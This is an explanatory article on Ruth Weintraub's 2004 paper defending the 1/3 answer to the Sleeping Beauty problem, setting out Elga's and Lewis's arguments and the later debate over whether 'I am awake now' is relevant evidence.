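# Ruth Weintraub's "Sleeping Beauty: A Simple Solution" (2004)

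## The problem and the two answers before 2004

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. A person wakes during an experiment, unable to tell what day it is, and must judge how likely it is that a coin landed heads. Most philosophers who have written about the case answer either 1/3 or 1/2. Ruth Weintraub's *Sleeping Beauty: A Simple Solution* (2004), a three-page paper in the journal *Analysis*, defends 1/3. In the abstract, Weintraub adopts a familiar argument for 1/3 and aims to undermine the premise behind 1/2, "that no new information has been received". Adam Elga and David Lewis had set the terms of the dispute in two earlier papers in the same journal.

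### The experiment and its vocabulary

The standard version of the problem comes from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. Beauty knows the whole plan in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

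The problem does not depend on the drug being real, since, as Elga notes, Beauty only has to believe that the arrangement is as described. Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who knew of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. A version had also appeared in a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein on decisions with imperfect recall. They gave reasons for two different answers and endorsed neither.

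Confidence is measured here as a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of something has credence 0.8 in it. The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalization, which says that after learning E, one's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal one's old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. The credence in every possibility that E excludes drops to zero, and the other credences are then scaled up by a common factor until they sum to 1. For example, before we know the result of rolling a fair die, each number has credence 1/6. If we then learn that the number is even, the credences in 1, 3 and 5 drop to zero, and those in 2, 4 and 6 double to 1/3.

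Evidence is relevant to how the coin fell only if it is more probable on one outcome than on the other. Beauty was going to wake at least once however the coin fell, so the fact that she wakes at some point in the experiment has probability 1 on both heads and tails. Conditionalizing on that fact therefore leaves her credence in heads unchanged.

The problem starts with self-locating information, which concerns when or where one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) includes John Perry's example of an amnesiac lost in the library at Stanford. He can read his own biography and a detailed account of the building and still not know who or where he is.

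Beauty is in a similar state about time. On waking, she knows that she is in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

T1 and T2 belong to the same possible world. In both, the coin lands the same way and Beauty wakes on the same two days; they differ only in which waking is her current one. Lewis had earlier proposed treating such cases with "centred" worlds, which are possible worlds with a particular person and time marked. Centred evidence is about where one is within a world, while uncentred evidence is about which world is actual.

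Conditionalization handles the passage of time badly because it can raise a credence to 1 but never lower it again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it therefore cannot describe a professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon and later rightly stops being certain. Beauty goes to sleep certain that it is Sunday and wakes up certain that it is not, so conditionalizing on her latest evidence is not enough to settle her case. Something else has to connect her credences on Sunday with her credences on Monday, and the two sides disagree about what.

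### Elga's argument for 1/3

Philosophers call someone who answers 1/3 a thirder and someone who answers 1/2 a halfer. Elga opens with a quick argument for each answer. The halfer argues that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 before the experiment and that she has no reason to change it on waking, because she always knew she would wake and so learns nothing new. The thirder argues that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga sides with the thirder, but he argues by comparing the three situations in pairs, without appealing to repetition or betting.

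Suppose first that Beauty learns on waking that the coin landed tails. She must then be in T1 or T2, which feel exactly the same to her and share every fact about the world. Elga concludes that she should give them equal credence. He needs only a very restricted principle of indifference, which applies to two indistinguishable positions within one world. Unrestricted principles, which tell people to spread credence evenly wherever they lack a reason to do otherwise, are notoriously contentious. By conditionalization, Beauty's credences after learning of tails equal her present credences given tails, so P(T1) = P(T2), where P stands for her credences on waking.

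The other comparison is between H1 and T1. The researchers will wake Beauty on Monday however the coin lands and need the toss only to decide whether to wake her again on Tuesday, so they could toss the coin either before or after the Monday waking. Elga holds that this choice should make no difference to her credence, so he assumes the later toss. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she knows that she is in H1 or T1. Her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and won't be tossed until that evening. H1 and T1 are therefore equally likely given that it is Monday, so P(H1) = P(T1).

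All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3. The coin landed heads only in H1, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3.

Elga openly accepts an awkward consequence of this answer, that Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday. He says that she receives no new information in between and suffers no mental mishap, since the researchers give her the drug only after the first waking. In a footnote, he defines "new information" narrowly, as evidence that rules out possible worlds the person's earlier evidence had left open. Waking rules out no such worlds, but the footnote does not address whether Beauty acquires evidence about her own position in time.

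Elga thinks the change is justified because Beauty's position in time has become relevant to whether the coin landed heads. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence must be the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is. She gives Monday 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so her credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

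In *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*, Monton (2002) accepted Elga's answer of 1/3 but rejected his explanation. He objected that Beauty's position in time was already relevant on Sunday. If she had been unsure of the day then, and had given each day of the week a credence of 1/7, her credence in heads would have been 0 supposing it was Tuesday and 1/2 supposing it was any other day, for an overall credence of 3/7. Her credence on Sunday was 1/2 only because she knew it was Sunday. Monton thought a better explanation was that she has since forgotten what day it is.

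Elga also concluded from the lack of new information that the case is a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Under this principle, roughly, anyone who is certain of having a particular credence tomorrow should have it today. Beauty is certain on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, yet 1/2 is plainly right on Sunday. Elga thought the case was a counterexample even to a weakened form of the principle, which applies only where the person expects neither new information nor a mishap.

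Monton considered a defence that van Fraassen could offer. Beauty could wake with a vague credence in heads covering the whole range from 0 to 1/2. Her Sunday credence would then lie within that range, and a more general form of Reflection would survive. Elga's argument cannot rule this out, because it assumes at every step that her credence is a single number. But conditionalization never raises a credence of 0, so if Beauty later learned that it was Monday, the bottom of her range would stay at 0, whereas Elga and Lewis agree that she should then have a definite and substantial credence in heads. Monton concluded that Reflection should not apply to people who forget.

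### Lewis's argument for 1/2

Lewis replied to Elga in 2001. He kept the comparison between T1 and T2 but dropped the one between H1 and T1. He replaced it with a principle that Monton quotes: "Only new relevant evidence, centred or uncentred, produces a change in credence". Lewis added that Beauty's evidence on waking, that she is in H1 or T1 or T2, is not relevant to heads versus tails.

Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, and she learns nothing relevant on waking, so it is still 1/2 then. When she is awake, heads is equivalent to H1, so P(H1) = 1/2. T1 and T2 split the remaining 1/2 equally, so each has probability 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

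| | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The last column shows the difficulty with Lewis's answer. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday evening, then once Beauty learns that it is Monday, she knows that the coin is fair and has not been tossed, yet she is supposed to be twice as confident of heads as of tails. Lewis accepted this. He held that learning it is Monday gives her evidence about the future, so the ordinary rule that credence should match a known chance does not apply. Few have been comfortable with this. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, a survey for mathematicians, Winkler (2017) calls the position hard to maintain because of the untossed coin.

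Halfers who follow Lewis to 2/3 are called Lewisian halfers. Others, the double halfers, say that the credence in heads is 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 after Beauty learns that it is Monday. But if H1 has credence 1/2, and heads and tails are equally likely given Monday, then T1 must also have credence 1/2, which leaves 0 for T2. A double halfer therefore has to say either that Beauty can be sure it is not Tuesday or that conditionalization is the wrong rule for news about the day. Winkler finds both responses in the later literature. Patrick Hawley denies that Beauty should be uncertain of the day, and Mikaël Cozic replaces conditionalization.

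Lewis calls "H1 or T1 or T2" evidence but denies that it favours either side of the coin. He expressly allows centred evidence to change credences, and Monton reads him as counting the learning of such a disjunction as a gain of new evidence. The premise in Weintraub's abstract, that Beauty has received no new information at all, is closer to the quick halfer argument that Elga sketched on his opening page. Refuting that premise would not refute Lewis. To do that, a critic has to show either that what Beauty learns on waking is more probable on tails than on heads, or that credences may change without relevant evidence.

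### Where the argument stood in 2003

Monton tried to show that credences may change without relevant evidence. He imagines Fred, who wakes from a long sleep in a windowless room, sees that his clock reads 11 a.m., and is confident that it is light outside. Fred drops the clock, it shatters, and in the excitement he forgets whether it had read 11 a.m. or 11 p.m. His confidence that it is light rightly falls, because he has lost the belief that the clock read 11 a.m. He could be described as now having the evidence that it read one or the other, but he already believed something stronger, so adding that belief would have changed nothing.

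Fred's case refutes Lewis's principle in the general form Lewis gave it, but it gives less support to 1/3 as the answer. Forgetting the day explains why Beauty's credence might change, but not what it should become, and Monton himself says that he has not argued directly for 1/3.

Also in 2002, Cian Dorr argued by analogy that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. In his variant, the researchers wake her on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands. After tails she gets the usual drug. After heads she gets a weaker one, which delays her memories of Monday for only the first minute after she wakes on Tuesday. When she first wakes, there are four possibilities, the usual three and heads-and-Tuesday, and she should give each a credence of 1/4. If a minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday. This doesn't favour any of the other three, so her credence in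 each rises to 1/3. Dorr saw no difference between this case and the original that could affect her credence in heads.

Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, a short note on Dorr's argument, accepted every number in the variant but denied that they carry over to the original. In the variant, Beauty might have discovered that the coin landed heads, because her memories might have come back. Their absence is therefore a reason to think heads less likely. In the original, no discovery could have made her certain of heads. Bradley wrote that she has "no non-indexical information to conditionalize on", meaning nothing she could state without words like "now" or "today".

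Apart from Dorr, thirders and halfers were closer than their answers of 1/3 and 1/2 suggest. Elga held that waking gives Beauty no new information, in his sense of the phrase, but that her credence changes anyway. Lewis held that waking gives her no relevant information, so her credence stays the same. Neither appealed to her waking as a reason to think tails more likely. Bradley's qualification identifies the gap this left, since "I am awake now" is indexical information that Elga's argument for 1/3 had not used.

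## Weintraub's argument, step by step

Weintraub used this indexical information against the halfers. The first part of her paper defends 1/3 for the familiar reason, given in her abstract, that there are two tails-wakings for every heads-waking. The second part rebuts the argument for 1/2. The abstract does not explain how, but several later authors describe the rebuttal.

### The count of wakings

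The abstract gives only the ratio of two to one, which can be illustrated with an example. Suppose the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times. About 500 tosses land heads and lead to one waking each, while about 500 land tails and lead to two each. Of the roughly 1,500 wakings, about 500, or 1/3, follow heads. Beauty cannot distinguish one waking from another, so thirders conclude that her credence in heads should be 1/3.

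Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, applies the count to a case in which the researchers wake Beauty on every day of the year after tails and on only one day after heads. The choice for her credence in heads is then between 1/2 and 1/366, and Groisman thinks 1/2 would be much harder to defend. A halfer could use the same case against the count. If Beauty follows it, she wakes more than 99.7 per cent sure that a fair coin landed tails, and she could have predicted on New Year's Eve that she would be this sure whether it landed heads or tails.

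Other critics object to the step from many runs to one. Franceschi (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty in Flatland*, argues that the argument for 1/3 mistakenly treats the experiment as if it were repeated. Beauty goes through it once, with one toss, so on this view her credence need not match a share of 1,500 wakings.

Burock (2022), in *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided*, turned this kind of complaint into a calculation. He takes a series of one or more runs, finds the proportion of wakings that follow heads, and averages that proportion over all the ways the coins could land. For a single run, the proportion is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so the average is 1/2.

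In a series of two runs, the coin lands heads twice with probability 1/4, and every waking is then a heads-waking. With probability 1/2 it lands heads once and tails once, and one waking in three is a heads-waking. With probability 1/4 it lands tails twice, and no waking is a heads-waking. The average proportion of heads-wakings is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12. For three runs, it is 1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 2/4 + 3/8 × 1/5 + 1/8 × 0 = 31/80.

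If *k* of *n* tosses land tails, there are *n* − *k* heads-wakings among *n* + *k* wakings. To get his average, Burock multiplies (*n* − *k*)/(*n* + *k*) by the probability of exactly *k* tails and sums the results for every *k* from 0 to *n*. He finds by computation that the average approaches 1/3 as *n* grows. This also follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of tosses landing heads approaches 1/2 in a long series. Burock concludes that the long-run argument, properly worked out, supports 1/2 for a single run, or at least does not favour 1/3.

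Burock's figures are correct, but he gives every series the same weight however many wakings it contains. Out of 400 series of two runs each, about 100 are all heads and contain 200 wakings. Another 200 are mixed and contain 600 wakings, 200 of them after heads. The remaining 100 are all tails and contain 400 wakings. So 400 of the 1,200 wakings follow heads, which is 1/3. Burock gets 5/12 because he averages across the 400 series, so each of the four wakings in an all-tails series counts half as much as each of the two in an all-heads series.

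In a footnote, Burock considers dividing the expected number of heads-wakings by the expected number of all wakings. For one run this is 1/2 divided by 3/2, or 1/3, and the result is the same for any number of runs. He correctly says that this is not how to calculate an expected proportion. But it is the right way to calculate what share of all wakings follow heads if 1,000 different people each go through the experiment once. The 1/3 figure therefore does not depend on anyone repeating the experiment, which also weakens Franceschi's objection.

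| Runs in the series | Burock's average | Share of all wakings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5/12 (about 0.417) | 1/3 |
| 3 | 31/80 (about 0.388) | 1/3 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3335 | 1/3 |

### Why the count is not enough

Lewis's credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give equal weight to runs and then divide the tails half between two wakings, while Elga's give equal weight to wakings. Lewis could accept every figure in the count and keep his answer. If Beauty guesses tails every time, she will be right at about 1,000 of the 1,500 wakings but in only about 500 of the 1,000 runs. The count does not settle whether she should base her credence on the proportion of wakings or the proportion of runs.

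Groisman compares the problem to a machine that tosses a coin many times and puts one green ball in a box for each heads and two red balls for each tails. The probability that a given toss adds a green ball is 1/2, but the probability of drawing a green ball from the full box is 1/3. To get from the count to a credence of 1/3, Beauty has to treat her present waking like a ball drawn at random from the full box, and halfers deny that she should.

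Measuring the accuracy of her credences leads to the same choice. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton looked for the credence that would minimise Beauty's inaccuracy, and Hawley (2010), in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, reports that their answer depended on whether they took the total or the average. They used Brier's rule, under which the penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth. If *x* is her credence in heads, she incurs (1 − *x*)² at a heads-waking and *x*² at each tails-waking. The expected total for a run is ½(1 − *x*)² + *x*², which is lowest when *x* is 1/3. If we instead average the penalties within each run, the expected figure is ½(1 − *x*)² + ½*x*², which is lowest when *x* is 1/2. (Hawley's footnote has these two results the wrong way round.)

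Letting credence follow Burock's average would create another problem. Suppose Beauty is in a series of two runs and divides her credence in each pair of toss results evenly among the wakings it would produce. Her credence that the current run's toss landed heads is then 5/12. If she learns that she is in the first run, conditionalizing leaves it at 5/12, but it would have been 1/2 if no second run were planned. The second toss has made her less confident that the first landed heads, even though it cannot affect the first. A halfer can avoid this by keeping to 1/2 however many runs there are, but then Burock's average is no longer the reason for the answer.

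The count therefore needs help from the second part of Weintraub's paper, which attacks the halfers' reason for staying at 1/2.

### Waking at some time and being awake now

Groisman credits Weintraub with distinguishing Beauty's knowledge all along that the researchers will wake her from her knowledge that they have woken her now. The quick halfer argument conflates the two. Karlander and Spectre (2010), in *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday*, quote Weintraub's description of the new information as "that one is now awake".

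On Sunday, Beauty is certain that she will wake at some time during the experiment. When she wakes, she learns that the present moment, whichever day it is, is one of her wakings. She could not have had that thought on Sunday, because the moment had not yet come and she could not pick it out as "now".

In Namjoong Kim's slightly different description of the argument, Weintraub counts waking as new evidence because it lets Beauty infer that the day is Monday or Tuesday, which she did not believe on Sunday. The two descriptions are compatible. In both, Beauty learns something about her position in time that rules out no possible world.

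A referee for Karlander and Spectre raised a difficulty with Weintraub's wording. Beauty is also awake on Sunday, and knows it, so she could have said "I am awake now" that day, and conditionalizing on it would hardly have lowered her credence in heads. Karlander and Spectre reply that the sentence expresses one proposition on Sunday and another on Monday, just as "it is raining now" can be true one day and false the next. They see no real conflict with Weintraub's account.

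But information can be new without being relevant. Beauty also learns that it is no longer Sunday, and that alone gives her no obvious reason to favour tails. Kim finds it persuasive that waking is new evidence about the time, but this does not show that it is evidence about the coin. Hawley makes the general point that arguing that Beauty gains relevant evidence is different from explaining how it is relevant. Weintraub tries to explain this with her example of coloured lights.

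### The three flashes

In Burock's description of the example, researchers put someone to sleep and toss a fair coin. After she wakes, they show her three flashes of light and erase her memory after each. If the coin landed heads, one flash is red and two are green. If it landed tails, two are red and one is green. She sees a red flash. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

| | Red flashes | Green flashes |
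|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2 |
| Tails | 2 | 1 |
| Credence in heads on seeing that colour | 1/3 | 2/3 |

According to Burock, Weintraub says the answer for red is obviously 1/3. Burock agrees, and gives 2/3 for green. The short derivation that follows may not be how Weintraub put it.

Before the subject takes the colour into account, her credence in heads is 1/2, and the present flash is equally likely to be any of the three. She therefore gives a credence of 1/6 to each of six possibilities, three with heads and three with tails. Seeing red rules out the two green flashes under heads and the one green flash under tails. One heads possibility and two tails possibilities remain, so her credence in heads is (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3. If she sees green, two heads possibilities and one tails possibility remain, so her credence in heads is (2/6) / (2/6 + 1/6) = 2/3.

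The color of the present flash is relevant evidence because the flash has a 1/3 probability of being red if the coin landed heads and a 2/3 probability if it landed tails. By contrast, the probability that the sequence contains at least one red flash is 1 on either result, so conditionalizing on that fact leaves her credence in heads at 1/2.

She knew from the start that she would see a red flash at some point, yet seeing it now rightly changes her credence in heads. The quick halfer argument is therefore invalid, because even if Beauty knew all along that she would wake, being awake now could still be evidence about the coin.

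Erasing the subject's memory makes the example resemble Beauty's situation. If she could remember the earlier flashes, she would know which of the three she was seeing, and a second red flash would prove that the coin had landed tails. Without those memories, every red flash gives her the same evidence.

The example also avoids the dispute over runs and wakings, because the subject sees three flashes whichever way the coin falls. Giving equal weight to runs leads to the same six credences of 1/6 as giving equal weight to flashes. A follower of Lewis can accept 1/3 here without abandoning any of Lewis's view, and Burock, a halfer about Sleeping Beauty, does accept it.

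That acceptance causes a problem for his earlier objection. In a single run of the flash experiment, the proportion of red flashes that follow heads is 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, so the expected proportion is 1/2. Yet Burock agrees that the subject's credence in heads on seeing red should be 1/3. He is therefore committed to accepting that the expected proportion for a single run is not a reliable guide to credence. This does not vindicate 1/3 in the original problem, since Burock also denies that waking is to Beauty what a red flash is to the subject of this experiment. But he has to rest his case on that difference rather than on the expected proportion.

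### Between Elga and Lewis

Like Elga, Weintraub answers 1/3, but she holds that Beauty gains relevant evidence when she wakes, which Elga denies. Karlander and Spectre report that Weintraub, like Frank Arntzenius, was not satisfied by Elga's explanation that Beauty's position in time has become relevant. They consider the problem serious, because if Elga is right, Beauty should change her mind about the coin with no change in her evidence, which violates the maxim that we should proportion our beliefs to the evidence. A thirder who can show that waking brings relevant evidence avoids this problem.

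Part of the disagreement is verbal. "I am awake now" is not new information in Elga's narrow sense, so Weintraub could accept his claim as he meant it. They still differ over whether information about one's position in time is what justifies Beauty's change in credence. Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, considers this the main division among thirders. He is among the thirders who say that Beauty reaches 1/3 by updating on new information, which he states as "I am awakened today by the experimenters". In a footnote, he writes that Weintraub explicitly agrees with him that Beauty gains relevant information and about what that information is.

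Weintraub rejects Lewis's answer of 1/2 but appears to share his rule that only new relevant evidence changes a credence. The abstract suggests this because she attacks the premise that Beauty has received no new information, but not the step from that premise to 1/2. Her dissatisfaction with Elga, who rejected that step, also suggests it. Neither is conclusive, because a critic can attack the premise of an argument without endorsing the rest of it.

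Weintraub may also hold a weaker rule than Lewis did. One such rule is Hawley's inertia, under which a person's credence should stay the same if she neither gains nor loses relevant evidence and her mind is working properly. Monton's case of Fred and the broken clock is not a counterexample to inertia, because the rule allows for lost evidence. Hawley says few thirders reject it, and he lists Weintraub among those who think Beauty gains evidence.

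Thirders can also use Inertia to argue that Beauty must have new evidence, since her credence was 1/2 on Sunday, it ought to be 1/3 now, and she has lost no evidence. But a halfer can use the same principle to argue that her credence should stay at 1/2 because she has no new evidence. If Weintraub had only the count of wakings, the dispute would be deadlocked. The flash case gives her an independent reason to think that an experience can be evidence even when the person knew it was coming.

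Lewis could agree about the flashes, since a red flash meets his condition of relevance. For Beauty's credence in heads to fall from 1/2 to 1/3 by conditionalization, "I am awake now" would have to be twice as probable on tails as on heads, as a red flash is. To refute Lewis, Weintraub has to show that waking is like a red flash in this respect.

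## The dispute over "I am awake now", 2004 to 2013

Terry Horgan's first paper on Sleeping Beauty is in the same issue of *Analysis* as Weintraub's. In it, he gives a calculation that the flash case leaves out, in which being awake now is twice as probable if the coin landed tails as if it landed heads.

### Horgan's four possibilities

Horgan repeats the calculation in his 2007 paper. When Beauty wakes, she knows that today is Monday or Tuesday and that the experimenters have woken her today. Horgan asks her to first set aside the second fact and the fact that she is awake now. Her remaining information allows the usual three possibilities and also heads-and-Tuesday. She gives each of the four a preliminary probability of 1/4.

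She then takes her waking into account again. She would be asleep in heads-and-Tuesday, so she drops that possibility, and the other three rise from 1/4 to 1/3 each. Her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Before she takes the waking into account, she divides her credence in heads equally between Monday, when the experimenters wake her, and Tuesday, when they do not. "I am awakened today" therefore has a probability of 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails. It favors tails two to one, as a red flash does, and would meet Lewis's demand for relevant evidence.

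Conditionalization normally starts from credences that the person held earlier, but Beauty never held these four credences. On Sunday she knew that it was Sunday, and by the time she wonders whether it is Monday or Tuesday, she is already awake. Horgan calls his method synchronic updating because both steps take place at one time. He regards ordinary conditionalization as a special case in which one starts from everything one knew before.

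Horgan says that Weintraub agrees with him about what the new information is and that it is relevant, but he doesn't say that she would calculate its effect in this way. An objection to the preliminary probabilities could therefore defeat Horgan's argument without undermining Weintraub's distinction between waking at some time and being awake now, although she would then need another way to show that being awake now is relevant.

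### White's random waking device

White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, grants that Beauty may learn something she would express as "I am awake now". On the halfer's behalf, he says it is hard to see how this could bear on the coin. He then changes the story so that waking is relevant on anyone's view.

In White's version, the researchers switch on a device that wakes Beauty with some chance *c*. They switch it on once, on Monday, after heads, and once each on Monday and Tuesday after tails. If *c* is 1, this is the original problem. If *c* is less than 1, Beauty might sleep through the whole experiment, so she learns something new when she wakes. Her waking is evidence for tails, because the device then has two chances to wake her.

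White's halfer conditionalizes on the fact that Beauty wakes at least once. On heads, its probability is *c*. On tails, she sleeps through both days with probability (1 − *c*)², so she wakes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)², which equals 2*c* − *c*². Her credence in heads should then be

½*c* / (½*c* + ½(2*c* − *c*²)) = *c* / (3*c* − *c*²) = 1/(3 − *c*).

| Chance *c* | Wakes at least once, on heads | Wakes at least once, on tails | Halfer's credence in heads | Horgan's credence in heads |
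|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 19/100 | 10/29 (about 0.345) | 1/3 |
| Close to 0 | *c* | Almost 2*c* | Close to 1/3 | 1/3 |

The thirder's answer doesn't depend on *c*. Elga's two comparisons work as before, because the device has the same chance of waking Beauty on either day after tails, and because a coin that the researchers have yet to toss is still fair once she learns that it is Monday. White thinks this can't be right. He argues that Beauty's credence should depend on *c* because *c* affects how strongly waking favours tails.

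White makes the point more vivid with a device that has a one-in-ten chance of waking Beauty each time it is used. The researchers switch it on once after heads and on 25 successive days after tails, so her chance of waking at all is 10 per cent after heads and about 93 per cent after tails. White says that such a large difference must affect her credence in heads, yet the thirder's answer is 1/26, or about 0.04, whether or not the device can fail. The halfer's answer is 1/2 with a device that never fails and about 0.10 with this one.

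Horgan replies that White's halfer has conditionalized on the wrong thing. Beauty learns that the device has woken her today, which is stronger than learning that it wakes her at least once. Each of the four possibilities starts at 1/4, as before. The probability that a possibility is true and the device wakes her today is *c*/4 for heads-and-Monday and for each of the two tails possibilities, and 0 for heads-and-Tuesday. Her credence in heads is therefore *c*/4 divided by 3*c*/4, and *c* cancels, leaving 1/3.

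Horgan can even agree with White that the effect of learning that she wakes at least once varies with *c*. Suppose Beauty takes in her evidence in two steps, first that she wakes at least once and then that today is a day on which she wakes. If *c* is 1/2, the first step lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/5 and the second lowers it to 1/3. If *c* is 1, the first step leaves her credence at 1/2 and the second lowers it to 1/3. If *c* is close to 0, the first step alone lowers it almost to 1/3. White is right that the effect of the first step depends on *c*, but on Horgan's figures the effect of the second does too, and together they always lead to 1/3.

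The two answers differ only because Beauty wakes twice in some tails runs. In 1,000 runs with *c* at 1/2, about 500 tosses land heads, and the device wakes her in about 250 of those runs. The 500 or so tails runs produce about 500 wakings, spread over 375 runs, with two wakings in 125 of them. Heads accounts for 250 of the 625 runs in which she wakes at all, which is 2/5, and for 250 of the 750 wakings, which is 1/3. As *c* shrinks, runs with two wakings become very rare and the two answers converge.

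White's case therefore raises again the choice between runs and wakings. It doesn't refute Horgan, who can explain why 1/3 holds for every *c*. But to do so he has to assume that "today" adds something relevant to "at least once", which White's halfer denies.

Horgan thinks thirders like Elga are in a worse position. If waking gives Beauty no new relevant information in the original problem, her strongest new information in White's version seems to be that she wakes at least once, and the effect of that does vary with *c*. Elga can still derive 1/3 from his two comparisons, but he can't use Horgan's account of where White goes wrong. He would also need to explain the fall to 1/3 differently for different values of *c*. Ordinary evidence about which world is actual accounts for nearly all of the fall when *c* is tiny and none of it when *c* is 1. Horgan allows that such thirders might find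 another answer. Weintraub can use Horgan's answer if, as he says, she has the same information in mind as he does.

### Can Beauty set aside being awake?

Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, credits Horgan with the clearest account of why Beauty has evidence against heads when she wakes, but argues that the account fails. He objects to Horgan's preliminary probability of 1/4 for heads-and-Tuesday, which he thinks should be 0.

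Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty: Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder*, sets out Pust's argument in full. Pust takes an epistemic probability to be the degree to which someone in a possible epistemic situation ought to believe a statement. Anyone in any such situation ought to be certain of "I am conscious now", so Beauty's preliminary probability for it must be 1. She also knows that she can be conscious now only if the experimenters have woken her today, so her preliminary probability for "I am awakened today" must be 1 too. That leaves 0 for heads-and-Tuesday, and updating on being awake then doesn't change her probabilities.

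One step assumes that Beauty's sleep is dreamless, because if she could be conscious in a dream, being conscious would not show that anyone had woken her. Horgan added this detail to the story, and Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, knows of no other author who has done so. Ackermans defends 1/3 in both of his papers, using a version of the story in which Beauty has lucid dreams.

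Horgan (2008), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, accepts that Beauty could never be in a situation in which heads-and-Tuesday was true, but says this is irrelevant. He uses "preliminary probability" to mean how strongly a chosen part of her information supports a statement. That part supports all four possibilities equally, so the preliminary probability of heads-and-Tuesday is 1/4, whether or not anyone could have only that information.

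An ordinary case gives Horgan some support. A patient wakes from an operation with no memory of the days before it. Her doctor tells her that a fair coin decided between two anaesthetics, and that nine patients in ten wake from the first but only one in ten from the second. She should be 90 per cent confident that she had the first. To work this out, she has to treat her waking as something that might not have happened, although she could never have been conscious and unsure whether she had woken.

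Pust could reply that someone else was once unsure of it, since the doctor did not know beforehand whether she would wake. Beauty's case could include a similar observer, such as a technician who knows the plan but has lost track of whether it is Monday or Tuesday and has not yet looked into her room. The technician could reasonably give heads-and-Tuesday a credence of 1/4. Beauty is not in the technician's situation, and it remains in dispute whether she may reason from the same starting point.

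Even if Pust is right, it doesn't follow that the answer is 1/2. Removing heads-and-Tuesday at the start leaves open how Beauty should divide her credence among H1, T1 and T2, and Elga's argument for dividing it equally uses no preliminary probabilities. Pust objects to the claim that waking is what lowers her credence in heads.

Pust answered Horgan's reply in 2013. In *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Horgan and Mahtani (2013) offered a new argument for 1/3 that they considered immune to two of Pust's earlier attacks. Their rule lets a person set aside information she already has, work out probabilities without it, and then conditionalize on it. Pust replied to this too, and Horgan (2015) defended the argument in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*.

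The new rule applies to old information as well as new. If that is legitimate, a halfer can't defend 1/2 merely by showing that Beauty learned nothing new on waking. Weintraub's abstract focuses on whether Beauty has received new information, but under this rule it matters more whether the information is relevant.

### Hawley's poster

Hawley accepts Horgan's two-step method for the sake of argument and tries to show that Beauty can exclude heads-and-Tuesday when assigning the preliminary probabilities, without using the fact that she is awake.

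Suppose a poster for the ballet *Sleeping Beauty* hangs on the outside of Beauty's door. She sees it on Sunday but can't see it from inside the room. If the coin lands tails, the poster stays up throughout. If it lands heads, someone takes the poster down at midnight on Monday and puts it back 24 hours later, while she sleeps. She knows all this.

Hawley says that Beauty is certain on Sunday that the poster is on the door and is still certain of it when she wakes. She also knows that the poster is not there on Tuesday if the coin landed heads. Together, these rule out heads-and-Tuesday without the news that she is awake. Horgan can't easily set aside the information about the poster, because Beauty had it on Sunday and it doesn't imply that anyone has woken her, since the poster is also there on Monday before she wakes.

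But Beauty's certainty about the poster depends on her being awake. She last saw it on Sunday, and if she doesn't know the day, she can't rule out Tuesday. In Hawley's version she can still be certain that it is on the door, because the researchers would have left her asleep on the one day when it might be missing. Suppose instead that they wake her on both days however the coin lands, and leave the arrangements for the poster unchanged. On waking, she should then give each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. The poster is missing in one of them, so she should be only 75 per cent confident that it is on the door.

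Hawley anticipates the objection that "the poster is on the door" conveys one thing on Sunday and another on Monday. He replies that Beauty remains certain of the sentence throughout. She may have to be awake to pick out a day as "today", he says, but she need not use the information that she is awake. The changed experiment also counts against this reply, because Beauty is awake in it and can pick out today, yet she should doubt that the poster is up.

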